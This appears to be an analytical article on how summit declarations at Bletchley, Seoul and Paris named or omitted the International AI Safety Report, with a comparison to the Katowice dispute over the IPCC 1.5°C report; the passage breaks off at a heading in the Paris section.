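# The International AI Safety Report in AI Summit Declarations and Outcomes

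## The AI summits and the report they commissioned

The International AI Safety Report reviews the scientific evidence on what the most capable AI systems can do, what harm they could cause and what techniques exist to limit that harm. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal. The report grew out of a series of international AI summits that began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park, England, where governments agreed to support a scientific review that would give them a common account of the risks. Summits followed in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, and a version of the report came out shortly before each one.

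Each summit produces outcome texts, which include declarations, ministerial statements, annexes, chair's summaries and sometimes commitments by companies. None of these is a treaty, but they show what governments were willing to endorse, so they are the natural place to look for what became of the report governments had commissioned.

| Summit | Dates | Host | Main outcome texts | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
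| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | Bletchley Declaration; Chair's Summary | Declaration: 28 countries and the EU (New Zealand joined in October 2024) |
| AI Seoul Summit | 21–22 May 2024 | Republic of Korea and United Kingdom | Seoul Declaration; Seoul Ministerial Statement; Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Declaration: 10 countries and the EU. Ministerial Statement: 27 countries and the EU. Commitments: 16 companies at first |
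| AI Action Summit, Paris | 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI (the Paris Statement) | About 60 countries and organisations |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | 16–21 February 2026 | India | New Delhi Declaration | 91 countries and organisations |

The official text of the New Delhi declaration, in the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), is dated 18–19 February, while the wider event ran from 16 to 21 February, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026). Published counts of the declaration's endorsers differ. The embassy's copy lists 89: 87 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*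 (2026) gives 88 endorsements on 21 February and 91 on 24 February, after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined. The embassy's list includes Bangladesh but not Costa Rica or Guatemala, so it probably dates from between those two counts.

### The commission at Bletchley

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government and agreed on the summit's first day, neither mentions the report nor asks for one, though a scientific report would serve two of its aims. The closest passage is the first item on its agenda for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the time. In it, the signatories undertook to work on "building a shared scientific and evidence-based understanding of these risks" and to keep that understanding current as capabilities grew. They also resolved to support an international network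 of research on frontier AI safety, so that policymakers would have the best available science.

A day later, on 2 November, the UK, as chair of the summit, issued a separate and much shorter statement, now on its website as *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). In it, the UK announced that the countries represented had agreed to support an "international, independent and inclusive" report on frontier AI, and that the UK, as host, had commissioned Bengio to chair it. The UK described the report as part of the commitment to shared scientific understanding made in the previous day's declaration. The two lists of countries are almost the same, but Mexico appears only under the statement, which brings the number of countries supporting the report to 29, plus the EU.

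Bengio and his writers had a narrow brief: to summarise the best existing research on frontier AI and identify where more was needed, without producing new material, and to publish before the next summit. They were to make no policy or regulatory recommendations, though the UK expected their work to "help to inform both international and domestic policy making". The UK also intended the report to complement work at the United Nations, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body.

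The documents from 2023 indicate that the UK government commissioned the report and the other countries agreed to help. A week before the summit, the UK published a discussion paper on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, and participants at Bletchley agreed that a shared international understanding was urgent. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that all the countries attending "welcomed the UK's initiative", that digital ministers committed to working together on the report, and that the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology commissioned Bengio. Later descriptions go further than these documents support. The UK government's press release for the 2025 edition, *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*, describes the report as "mandated" by more than 30 countries, and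 in a 2026 foreword Bengio writes of a mandate from world leaders.

Neither the declaration nor the statement of 2 November committed governments to formally receive, debate or answer the finished report. A later summit could therefore omit any mention of it without breaking a commitment made at Bletchley.

### How the report is made

The rules of 1 February 2024, set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), give most of the authority to the chair, Bengio. He sets the scope, chooses the writing group, appoints senior advisers and has the final decision on content, including the wording. The rules call for a breadth of views, and his choice of advisers suggests that he took this seriously. Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who both warn that people could lose control of advanced AI, have served alongside Arvind Narayanan, who expects AI to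 behave much more like an ordinary technology. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) puts the number of contributing experts at 96. For the 2026 edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) put it at over 100, with a writing team of more than 30.

Governments take part in the report by nominating members of its Expert Advisory Panel. For the 2025 edition, 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated one member. Some countries chose academics: India nominated a professor from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, and China nominated a researcher from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Others chose officials, such as Saif Khan of the US Department of Commerce. The UK's press release wrongly describes all 100 or so experts as "put forward" by governments and international bodies, which nominated only the panel. The 2026 panel has nominees from the same three organisations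 and 29 of the same countries, but none from the United States.

The panel advises on the report but does not approve it. Under the 2024 rules, it meets at least twice while a version is in preparation, comments on drafts and sees a near-final text. The chair and the secretariat look for consensus. If they cannot find it, Bengio decides, and a member who still disagrees may have the objection recorded in a footnote or an appendix. These rules formally covered only the interim report and the 2025 edition, but the 2026 arrangement is the same in substance. For that edition, the panel gave "technical feedback only", and the writers jointly had full discretion over the content.

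The report's process differs from that of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which the UK named as its inspiration. Government delegates must approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line before publication, whereas governments can object to a sentence in the AI report but cannot remove it. This keeps the report independent, but it also means that no government has agreed to any of its sentences. Both editions carry a disclaimer that the text does not necessarily represent, or does not represent, the views of the governments that supported it. Publicity material describes the report as "backed" by some thirty countries and organisations, but this mainly means that they nominated panel members, which is a much weaker commitment than endorsing the findings.

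Staff of the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body now called the AI Security Institute, run the largely British secretariat with Mila, the Quebec research institute where Bengio was scientific director when the 2025 edition came out. The secretariat helps recruit writers, convenes the panel, collects its comments and coordinates the resulting edits. It also advises the chair on making the text suitable for policy readers. The British Crown owns the report's copyright.

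The UK government's page *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says there was "no industry or government influence over the content". Taken literally, that is too strong. Companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed the 2025 edition, as did civil society groups, and the writers incorporated comments where they saw a need. Under the rules, however, no company or government could insist on a change.

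The ban on recommendations shapes the text as much as the chair's authority does. Writers may describe a safeguard, say how well it works and point out where the evidence is thin, but they may not tell governments to require it. The report therefore gives the people who draft summit declarations no proposals to accept or reject. They can welcome the report, cite a finding to support something they want to do, or leave it out. The report might also reach governments through its panel members, who are to share and promote the findings in their own countries, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice on panel membership.

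### Versions and publication dates

The report's title changed several times. It was called the "State of the Science" report in November 2023 and the International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety by February 2024. The interim version appeared that May as the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, and the present name dates from January 2025. The May 2024 and January 2025 versions were two iterations of a single first report. The rules scheduled one for the second quarter of 2024 and a fuller one for the fourth. The second came about a month late, but before the Paris summit.

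| Version | Published | Summit that followed | Days before it opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | 17 May 2024 | Seoul, 21 May 2024 | 4 |
| 2025 edition | 29 January 2025 | Paris, 10 February 2025 | 12 |
| First key update | 15 October 2025 | New Delhi, 16 February 2026 | 124 |
| Second key update | 25 November 2025 | New Delhi, 16 February 2026 | 83 |
| 2026 edition | 3 February 2026 | New Delhi, 16 February 2026 | 13 |

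The last gap is 15 days if counted to 18 February, the first of the two dates on the New Delhi Declaration. However the gaps are counted, the public had each main version for about two weeks at most before the summit it was meant to inform, and for less than a week before Seoul. Governments with a nominee on the panel saw the report earlier, because panel members comment on drafts.

The science in each edition is slightly out of date by the time it is published. Writing on the 2025 edition stopped on 5 December 2024, 55 days before it came out. In between, OpenAI released early test results for a model called o3, which did much better than its predecessors on hard tests of programming and scientific reasoning. Bengio added a note at the front warning readers that AI had become more capable since the writing stopped.

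The key updates were a response to this problem. In the foreword to the first, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), Bengio explains that the field moves too quickly for a single yearly publication, with significant changes sometimes arriving within weeks. That update covered capabilities and their implications for risk. The second, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), covered technical safeguards and risk management. Both are shorter than a full edition. The drafters of the New Delhi Declaration therefore had recent material from the same team that had been public for months, which the drafters in Paris had lacked.

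The report's scope has also narrowed. The 2025 edition covered general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, and included bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. For 2026, Bengio and his colleagues dropped those subjects and covered only what they call emerging risks, which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They did this partly to avoid duplicating the work of a new United Nations scientific panel on AI.

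The November 2023 statement provided for one report before one summit, so continuing the work required a new decision. The UK announced that decision on 29 January 2025, 12 days before the Paris summit opened, in the notes to editors of its press release for the 2025 edition. It would continue to provide the secretariat "until a suitable long-term international home is agreed", and Bengio would remain chair for 2025. On the edition's page, the UK adds that it had agreed with participating countries to continue the secretariat. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) notice, by July 2025 the UK had updated the list of panel members and was describing a second publication that would build on the first.

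The 2026 edition has no newer mandate. In their forewords, Bengio and Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister whose government was about to host the New Delhi summit, both trace it to Bletchley Park. The secretariat was still at the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, and the report did not yet have its long-term international home.

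## What counts as a declaration using a scientific report

The simplest way for governments to use a scientific report in an outcome text is to name it, which means mentioning it by title. A sentence that welcomes a report only names it. Governments rely on a report when they give it, or one of its findings, as a reason for something they say or will do. For example, they might promise money for research on AI safeguards because the report found the existing ones weak.

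In a content match, the text makes the same point as the report without mentioning it. This is harder to interpret because a reader cannot tell where the drafters got the point. Governments can also say they look forward to a further edition, as ministers did at Seoul. This gives the writers a reason to continue, but it commits nobody to accepting what they write next. Finally, governments can act on a finding, for example by changing a law or a budget because of it. This use is the hardest to establish because governments usually act at home, months later and for several reasons. Since the AI report makes no recommendations, each government also has to decide what to do about a finding.

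Presenting the report at a summit does not count as a declaration using it. The host can invite Bengio to present it without asking the other governments, whereas everyone who signs a declaration has accepted its wording. A presentation may well influence its audience, but it does not show what governments were willing to put in writing together.

### From "take note" to "endorse"

When governments name a report, the verb they choose indicates how far they are willing to endorse it. The table ranks seven common verbs roughly by how much support they express, with examples from the December 2018 UN climate conference in Katowice, Poland. Most come from the decisions in the UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties on its twenty-fourth session* (2019). The parties are the countries that have joined the UNFCCC, the UN's climate convention.

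| Verb | What it conveys | Example from Katowice |
|---|---|---|
| Take note of | Governments have seen the document | The parties took note of the outcome of a dialogue on climate efforts |
| Note | The same, though "with concern" or "with appreciation" can colour it | They noted a scientific report on 1.5°C of warming |
| Acknowledge | Governments accept that something is so | They acknowledged that the dialogue was inclusive |
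| Recognise | Governments accept that something has a certain role or importance | They recognised the role of climate scientists in informing their work |
| Welcome | Governments approve | They welcomed an assessment of climate finance, "in particular its key findings" |
| Commend | Governments praise the work or the people who did it | Several groups of countries commended the work of a fund for climate adaptation |
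| Endorse | Governments adopt the content as their own view | The United States said it had not endorsed the findings on 1.5°C |

The UN General Assembly has ruled that the two most noncommittal verbs, "takes note of" and "notes", are "neutral terms that constitute neither approval nor disapproval". The wording comes from *Meaning of the terms “takes note of” and “notes”* (2001), a one-sentence draft decision from the Assembly's president. In it, the Assembly "reiterates" the point and cites an annex to its own rules of procedure, so it was restating an existing rule. It adopted the text on 7 September 2001 as decision 55/488, according to its entry for *Meaning of terms “takes note of” and “notes”* (2001). The ruling covers the Assembly's own documents and does not bind climate conferences or AI summits, although most of the governments there also sit in the Assembly and know the convention.

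The rest of the scale depends on usage. Diplomats could reasonably disagree about the order in the middle, such as whether "recognise" is warmer than "acknowledge", but they treat both as warmer than "note". At Katowice, Elina Bardram, a European Commission official, said that politicians needed the courage "to not just take note but to acknowledge" the science, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Stands with Russia and Saudi Arabia against Climate Science*.

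A neutral verb can still seem unenthusiastic. In the Paris Statement of 2025, governments "noted" earlier voluntary commitments on AI safety. A commentary published by eTrade for all, a development partnership led by the UN's trade body, placed that verb "just short of ignoring and far from endorsing". This reading is harsher than the Assembly's ruling but compatible with it. "Noted" expresses no disapproval. Choosing it would reveal a disagreement if some governments had asked for a more supportive word and others had refused, but the verb alone does not show whether that happened.

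### Katowice, 2018: "welcome" or "note"

Governments raised this question in an open meeting at Katowice, about a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The report covered what global warming of 1.5°C would do and how countries could stay within that limit. The convention's parties had invited the IPCC to write it in 2015, in the decision that adopted the Paris Agreement, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 1–6 October 2018* (2018). Small island states had pushed hard for the report because they saw the limit as a matter of survival.

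Governments accepted the report at an IPCC meeting in South Korea in October 2018. Saudi Arabia withheld its agreement until it faced being singled out as the only country blocking acceptance. The United States allowed the report to be accepted but said it was not endorsing the findings.

Two months later, on 8 December, the climate convention's scientific advisory body met in Katowice to agree on its conclusions. *A storm in a Katowice tea cup* (2018), a post on the forest and climate policy blog REDD-Monitor, includes a transcript. The chair, Paul Watkinson, had proposed a paragraph in which the parties "noted" the report and "welcomed the efforts" of the experts who wrote it. The Maldives, speaking for the small island states, asked the parties to welcome the report itself. The least developed countries, the EU, Norway, Canada, South Korea and many others supported the request.

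Four oil-producing countries preferred Watkinson's wording, but they did not all give the same reason. The American delegate accepted the draft and repeated that the IPCC's acceptance of the report did not imply endorsement by the United States. A State Department spokesman later told Scientific American that to welcome the report "would denote endorsement". Russia's delegate was happy to welcome the authors' work but saw no need to welcome the report. Kuwait wanted to keep the text as it was.

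Saudi Arabia's delegate argued on procedural grounds that there was nothing to discuss until somebody formally objected to the draft, and that the island states had only made a counter-proposal. St Kitts and Nevis then objected. A few days later, Ayman Shasly, a senior Saudi negotiator, gave a more substantive reason in an interview with Hickman (2018), *The Carbon Brief Interview*. He said that welcoming the report would mean "giving legitimacy" to a document with gaps in its science.

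Watkinson suspended the meeting, and delegates huddled in front of the stage to negotiate for more than an hour. He came back with a compromise that deleted the sentence noting the report but still welcomed the experts' efforts, with the report's title in a footnote. The EU, Colombia, the Maldives and Ethiopia rejected it as too weak. Because there was no consensus, the whole item moved to the next session, in June 2019, under the convention's rule 16. The advisory body ended its session with no conclusion on the report because the report's supporters preferred that to a weak one.

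The full conference returned to the question a week later, and its final decision devotes six paragraphs to the report. In them the parties:

- recognised the IPCC's role in providing scientific input;
- thanked the IPCC and the scientific community for the report, "reflecting the best available science";
- welcomed its "timely completion";
- invited one another to use its information in their discussions;
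- asked the advisory body to consider it in June 2019;
- encouraged continued support for the IPCC.

Carbon Brief's *COP24* (2018) called the wording "somewhat fudged", since the parties welcomed the completion of the report and not the report itself. That is fair about the verb, but looking only for the word "welcome" would underrate the text. The phrase "the best available science" is a judgement on the report's quality, and all four objectors let it stand, although Shasly had complained of scientific gaps only days earlier.

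The next round, in Bonn in June 2019, went worse for those who wanted the report to influence the negotiations. According to Climate Home News' *UN report on 1.5C blocked from climate talks*, an earlier draft of the conclusions stressed the "risks and uncertainties" of the report's methods, following pressure from oil and gas producers led by Saudi Arabia. The final conclusions, the UNFCCC's *Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change Special Report on Global Warming of 1.5°C* (2019), leave out that passage. In five paragraphs, the parties praise the report, repeat the phrase "best available science" and declare the advisory body's work on the item complete, ending their formal discussion of it.

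An article on REDD-Monitor questioned whether the verb mattered and suggested the negotiators could have spent the time on something more useful. The governments that fought over it clearly disagreed. The dispute also brought publicity that the objectors cannot have wanted. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–15 December 2018* (2018) described a "media tsunami" that may have made up for the lack of strong language in the final decision. But Ronny Jumeau, who had negotiated for Seychelles in Paris, complained at Katowice that people were negotiating as if the report had never come out.

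### Where the comparison with the AI report fails

Governments had a much larger role in the 1.5°C report than they have in the AI report. They approve the IPCC's summaries line by line and accept the longer chapters behind them as a whole, which means agreeing that the chapters give a "comprehensive, objective and balanced view" of the subject (IPCC, 2024). De Pryck and Hulme (2022) argue in *Governmental Approval* that approving the summaries makes governments active participants in the assessment and gives them ownership of its content.

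At Katowice, the Maldives' delegate pointed out that governments had already accepted the IPCC report, so refusing to welcome it looked like going back on their word. That argument doesn't apply to the AI report, because governments never approved it. For the same reason, a welcome from ministers is more informative for the AI report than for an IPCC report, since it may be their first joint statement on the contents.

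The rules for adopting texts also differ. The climate convention works by consensus among nearly 200 parties, so four countries could block a word almost everyone else wanted. At an AI summit, a government that dislikes a declaration can refuse to sign while the others go ahead. The host may still remove a sentence to keep an important signature, but it does not have to. The climate convention also had the climate report on its agenda, and delegates had to state their positions aloud. Governments at Bletchley made no such arrangement for the AI report, and officials negotiate the summit texts largely in private.

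### Hard cases

It is easy to find decisions that name a report without relying on it. In another Katowice decision, on loss and damage from climate change, the parties noted the 1.5°C report in the preamble but made no visible use of it. In the same decision, they welcomed a task force's report on people displaced by climate change, attached recommendations based on the task force's work and invited governments to consider them. A count of mentions would treat the two reports alike, though only the task force's report shaped what the parties asked governments to do.

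When a declaration states a finding without naming its source, the finding may have come from any of several places. In the main Katowice decision, the parties stressed "the urgency of enhanced ambition" in cutting emissions. The 1.5°C report supports that, but island states had been demanding deeper cuts since at least 2015, before the IPCC wrote it. Similarly, the signatories of the Bletchley Declaration expressed concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology before Bengio's team started writing its report, so a later summit text that lists the same concerns could be repeating Bletchley. A distinctive match, such as an unusual term or a figure that first appeared in the report, is better evidence that a declaration used it.

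An omission is even harder to interpret. The Paris Statement, for example, doesn't mention the AI report. A text may omit a report because nobody proposed mentioning it, perhaps because the drafters didn't have it in mind or thought it out of place. A mention may also have been proposed and then removed, which would suggest nearly the opposite about the report's standing, since at least one government thought the mention worth having and another thought it worth removing.

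The best evidence of a deletion is an early draft that names the report followed by a later one that does not. The drafts will not usually show who removed the mention or why, and the reason may only have been to shorten the text. A deletion does not always harm the report. At Bonn, negotiators removed the passage casting doubt on the IPCC's methods, and Gebru Jember Endalew, who negotiated for the least developed countries, told Climate Home News that he preferred saying nothing to a list of complaints about the science.

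Negotiators' accounts can reveal the motive, but negotiators have an interest in blaming the other side. *Saudi Arabia accused of nixing emissions mention at UN climate talks* (Galey, 2019) cites delegates and unnamed sources who said during the Bonn talks that Saudi Arabia had moved to keep the report's findings out of the decisions. Shasly's interview is stronger evidence that Saudi Arabia objected, because he was describing his own government's position, but it is weaker evidence of the motive, because he spoke of gaps in the science while critics pointed to Saudi oil revenue.

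It is harder to show that nobody proposed mentioning the report. A complete set of drafts that never mention it would be good evidence, especially if negotiators from several delegations also remembered no such proposal. A single leaked draft that doesn't mention it proves little, because a government may have suggested a mention earlier or in a meeting that left no record. Without drafts or negotiators' accounts, a reader can tell that governments left the report out, but not why they did.

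## Seoul 2024: ministers name the interim report and look forward to the full one

Governments agreed on three texts at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024 and named the report in two of them. World leaders did not mention it in their main text, the Seoul Declaration, but in an annex on AI safety science they said they intended to use it in making policy. The next day, a larger group of ministers noted the interim report and looked forward to the final one.

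| Text | Who agreed it | Passage on the report | Kind of use | What signatories undertake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration, 21 May | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU | None | None | Nothing about the report |
| Seoul Statement of Intent (annex to the Declaration), 21 May | The same leaders | They intend to use "assessments such as" the report to "guide and align" policies, "where appropriate" | Naming, with a promise of future reliance | To draw on assessments of this kind when each government sees fit |
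| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 22 May | Ministers of 27 countries and an EU representative | They "note" the interim report, "resolve" to advance future reports and "look forward to" the final version | Naming | To work together on future reports |

### Two sessions with different guest lists

The leaders met online. The day before, Nam (2024) reported in *AI Seoul Summit to explore ideas on safety, innovation, inclusivity* that the hosts had invited the leaders of the G7 countries, Singapore and Australia, along with the heads of the UN, the EU and the OECD. The hosts had not invited China to this session, though a Chinese official was to join the ministers. Ten countries signed the leaders' texts: South Korea and all nine countries it had invited.

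The ministers met in Seoul, and attendance largely depended on participation in the report. The summit programme in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) describes the session as including 30 countries, the EU and the UN, "who are participating in the International AI Safety Report". *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, Fox and colleagues, 2024) lists the interim report's advisory panel by country. All 27 countries that signed the Ministerial Statement, which names the report, had a nominee on that panel. Brazil, China and Ireland were the only countries with a nominee that did not sign.

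Ten countries and the EU signed the Statement of Intent, which has the stronger wording. All of them also signed the weaker text, which has 27 signatory countries. The hosts had not invited the other 17, among them India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico and Saudi Arabia, to the session where the stronger text was agreed, so the missing signatures do not mean that those countries refused to sign. The hosts could have offered the stronger wording to the ministers a day later, but the published texts do not show whether anyone proposed it.

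### What the leaders wrote

The UK government's official text of the nine-paragraph *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) does not mention the report. In the Declaration, the leaders noted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary pledges by AI companies. They welcomed the OECD's updated AI principles and a UN General Assembly resolution on AI, and they looked forward to the final report of the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI. They named this expert report rather than Bengio's, which all ten countries had agreed at Bletchley to support.

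The report's absence from the main text of the Declaration probably reflects a division of labour more than any lack of enthusiasm for Bengio's work. In paragraph 4 the leaders welcomed the Statement of Intent, which they annexed to the Declaration and which contains their sentence about the report. By signing the Declaration, they therefore indirectly approved a text that names the report. But someone who read only the main text would think they had ignored it.

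In paragraph 2.2 of the annex, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), the leaders affirm that they intend to use common scientific understanding through "assessments such as the International AI Safety Report". They want these assessments to "guide and align" their own policies, "where appropriate", and to support innovation that is safe, secure and trustworthy.

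This wording is the closest the Seoul texts come to relying on the report. The parties at Katowice had only invited one another to use the IPCC's report in their discussions. The Seoul leaders wrote about their own policies, and "guide" directly describes how a scientific report might influence policy. "Align" adds the hope that governments reading the same evidence would adopt compatible rules.

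However, the leaders only promise to rely on the report. They cite none of its findings and name no policy that would follow from one. A government could also ignore the report and still claim to have kept the promise. "Such as" allows it to use some other assessment, "where appropriate" lets it judge when relying on one is appropriate, and the sentence ends with the condition that everything be "in line with our governance frameworks".

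The leaders neither "note" nor "welcome" the report in this sentence, so the ranking of diplomatic verbs is little help in interpreting it. They treat the report as a tool and express no opinion on whether its contents are right. The interim version had been public for four days and the full one did not yet exist, so paragraph 2.2 is better evidence of confidence in the project than of agreement with its findings.

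Officials were already using the title in that sentence as a short title before the report formally adopted it in January 2025. It appears in the summit programme and in the South Korean minister's foreword to the interim report. The same words are in the Office of the President of the Republic of Korea's copy of the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), dated 21 May 2024, so they are not a later correction.

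Most of the Statement of Intent concerns cooperation among AI safety institutes, the public bodies that several countries had set up to test advanced models. The leaders planned for these institutes to share information about models, monitor harms and create evaluations together. The UK government's press release on the leaders' session, *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*, covers this network at length but does not mention the report. In *The AI Seoul Summit*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson treat the growth of the institutes and their agreement to cooperate as the summit's substantive results. They mention the report only as something started at the Bletchley summit.

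### What the ministers wrote

The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) includes the ministers' statement, which addresses the report near the end, in paragraph W2. The ministers noted the publication of the "independent interim" report and "its work to facilitate a shared evidence-based understanding" of frontier AI risks. They resolved to work together to advance "future evidence-based reports on AI risk" and said they looked forward to the report's final version before the summit in France.

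"Note" is a neutral verb, and the ministers used warmer ones elsewhere. In the paragraph just before, they commended South Korea and the UK for their work as co-chairs, and earlier they affirmed "the unique role of AI safety institutes". They called the report independent and its approach evidence-based, which is mild praise for how Bengio's team worked, but they did not say that the findings were sound. Some governments may have resisted a stronger verb, but a simpler explanation is that the report was five days old and Bengio's team had called it interim.

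The second part of W2 has the strongest verb, "resolve", and is the only part that calls for any action by signatories, though the action is vague. The ministers wrote of "reports" in general, not Bengio's specifically, and mentioned no money, timetable or secretariat. Still, twenty-seven governments now said that there should be more than the single report agreed in November 2023. The UK announced eight months later that it would keep the secretariat going.

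The ministers set a public deadline for the writers by looking forward to the final version, but they did not commit to discussing it in France, responding to it or mentioning it in the next declaration. The UK government overstated the ministers' paragraph in its closing press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, where it said that the report would "continue to underpin this shared approach to AI safety science". "Underpin" implies that governments were building on the report, but 27 of them had only noted it.

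France and India, the hosts of the next two summits, both signed the Ministerial Statement. France had also signed the leaders' texts, and so had said that it intended to let assessments like the report guide its policies and that it looked forward to the final version before its own summit. India had agreed only to W2.

China signed neither the Ministerial Statement nor the leaders' texts. It did attend the ministers' session in person, and the UK's press release speaks of its engagement in the day's talks without explaining why it is missing from the list of signatories. Landi (2024), in *Nations agree to develop shared risk thresholds for AI*, reported plainly that China took part but did not sign. A separate list of participants, also in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), names 20 governments, and China is the only one of them that did not sign. (The list cannot be a full guide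 to who signed, since eight signatories, including Mexico and the Netherlands, are not on it.)

W2 seems unlikely to have kept China from signing the Ministerial Statement. Yi Zeng, China's nominee on the report's panel, praised the interim version in the UK government's press release for its launch, *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight*, and said it included his main suggestions. The statement also covers outside testing of frontier models, human rights law and much else that a government might decline to endorse. Because China backed the report through its nominee but did not sign the statement that named it, a list of signatories is a poor guide to which governments supported the report.

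### Presentation and reception

Under the programme for the ministers' day, participants in the session on AI safety were to "draw on" the interim report in discussing emerging risks and ways to reduce them, and to talk about next steps for the final version. Benjamin Prud'homme of Mila, a member of the report's secretariat, presented it at the summit, according to *Consul General Visits Mila*, from South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Bengio writes in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* that the report was delivered to the summit on 22 May, the day of the ministers' session.

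The two ministers who chaired that session, Michelle Donelan of the UK and Lee Jong-Ho of South Korea, had each written a foreword to the report. Donelan hoped it would be "a valuable input for the challenging policy choices that lie ahead", and Lee called it "vital groundwork for global collaboration". Both forewords were warmer about the report than the statement the two ministers then agreed with their colleagues. Lee also hoped that discussions based on the report would lead to ways of reducing risk that suited developing as well as developed countries, a concern raised throughout the summit.

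On 23 May Saqib Bhatti, a junior technology minister, gave the House of Commons a short overview of the report's findings (Parallel Parliament, *AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). He called its production in six months "an extraordinary achievement", since the IPCC takes five to seven years between reports.

Besides Donelan and Bengio, the launch press release quotes 13 experts, all of whom had worked on the report as writers, senior advisers or panel members. Their praise is therefore not an independent assessment. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University called the report "timely and authoritative", and Bronwyn Fox, the chief scientist of Australia's national science agency, called it "brave and insightful". The experts' comments do show that a varied group of contributors was content to be associated with the result, which matters for a report meant to bridge disagreements.

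Outside coverage emphasized the experts' disagreement, including in the headlines of Computer Weekly (*Report highlights disagreement among experts on AI safety*) and The Independent (*AI experts ‘uncertain’ on technology’s future, report says*). They were following the UK's own press release, which had stressed the "lack of universal agreement". The emphasis was fair, since Bengio and his colleagues wrote that research on general-purpose AI was "not yet settled science". Some of the experts they surveyed thought a slowdown was by far the most likely outcome, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or likely. They also reported that experts disagreed about the likelihood of large-scale harms, including AI-enabled biological attacks and a loss of control over AI.

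The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German liberal foundation, saw the uncertainty in the interim report as a major challenge for regulation. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, saw the report as an apparent attempt to copy the IPCC, which had given climate negotiators a baseline of agreed facts. In May 2024 Bengio's team could supply only part of such a baseline. It could also tell ministers what the experts disagreed about and why, which was useful, but ministers can more easily note disagreements than cite them as the reason for a policy.

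### The promise on thresholds

The summit's most ambitious promise follows the paragraph on the report. In W3, the ministers said they planned to work with companies, civil society and academics to identify the thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations", and to define the capabilities that could create such a risk. Earlier in the statement they had given examples, such as a model that could meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. They wanted proposals ready for consideration before the summit in France, less than nine months later.

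Such a threshold would give governments a common test. If a model's capabilities without safeguards exceeded the agreed level, governments would treat the risk as severe until its developer had dealt with it. The ministers listed factors an assessor might consider, including a model's capabilities and tendencies, the strength of its safeguards, its foreseeable misuse and how many people it reached. They gave no numbers and did not say what should happen to a model that exceeded the threshold.

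The wording of W3 is cautious. The ministers "plan to collaborate", "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration", which means they intend to try to draft something that governments could then discuss. The UK's press release went further, announcing that 27 nations had committed to work together on severe risks and had agreed to develop shared thresholds, and Bhatti told the Commons that "countries agreed to set thresholds". The headline of Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* said the countries were setting "red lines", although the article criticised the statement because it "lacked specificity".

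The ministers connected this work to the report only by giving both the same deadline. They could not have asked Bengio's team to propose thresholds, because his brief excluded policy recommendations, which include choosing the level at which a risk becomes unacceptable. The team could, however, have supplied evidence for other people's proposals. Its interim findings suggested that the job would be difficult, because the capabilities of general-purpose AI were "difficult to estimate reliably and define precisely" and every existing method of assessing the risks had limitations. The ministers acknowledged in W3 that some risks needed more empirical data.

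Both promises now depended on the next summit, and French officials had told CSIS that safety would be only one of its five topics. The South Korean hosts had already added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda alongside safety. Allen and Adamson saw some merit in the criticism that this diluted what had made Bletchley distinctive, but the governments at Seoul still named the report twice.

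## Paris 2025: the full report is left out of the statement

The full report came out in time for the AI Action Summit in Paris, as ministers at Seoul had hoped. About 60 governments and international bodies agreed to the summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which does not mention the report.

The signatories had room to mention the full report. In six paragraphs, they name UN General Assembly resolutions, the Global Digital Compact (a UN agreement on digital cooperation), UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, the African Union's AI strategy, the G7's Hiroshima process and the work of several other organisations. They also look forward to four coming events, including a summit in Kigali and an AI conference. They describe science as one of the three principles behind their actions but cite no scientific work.

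### What the signatories wrote instead

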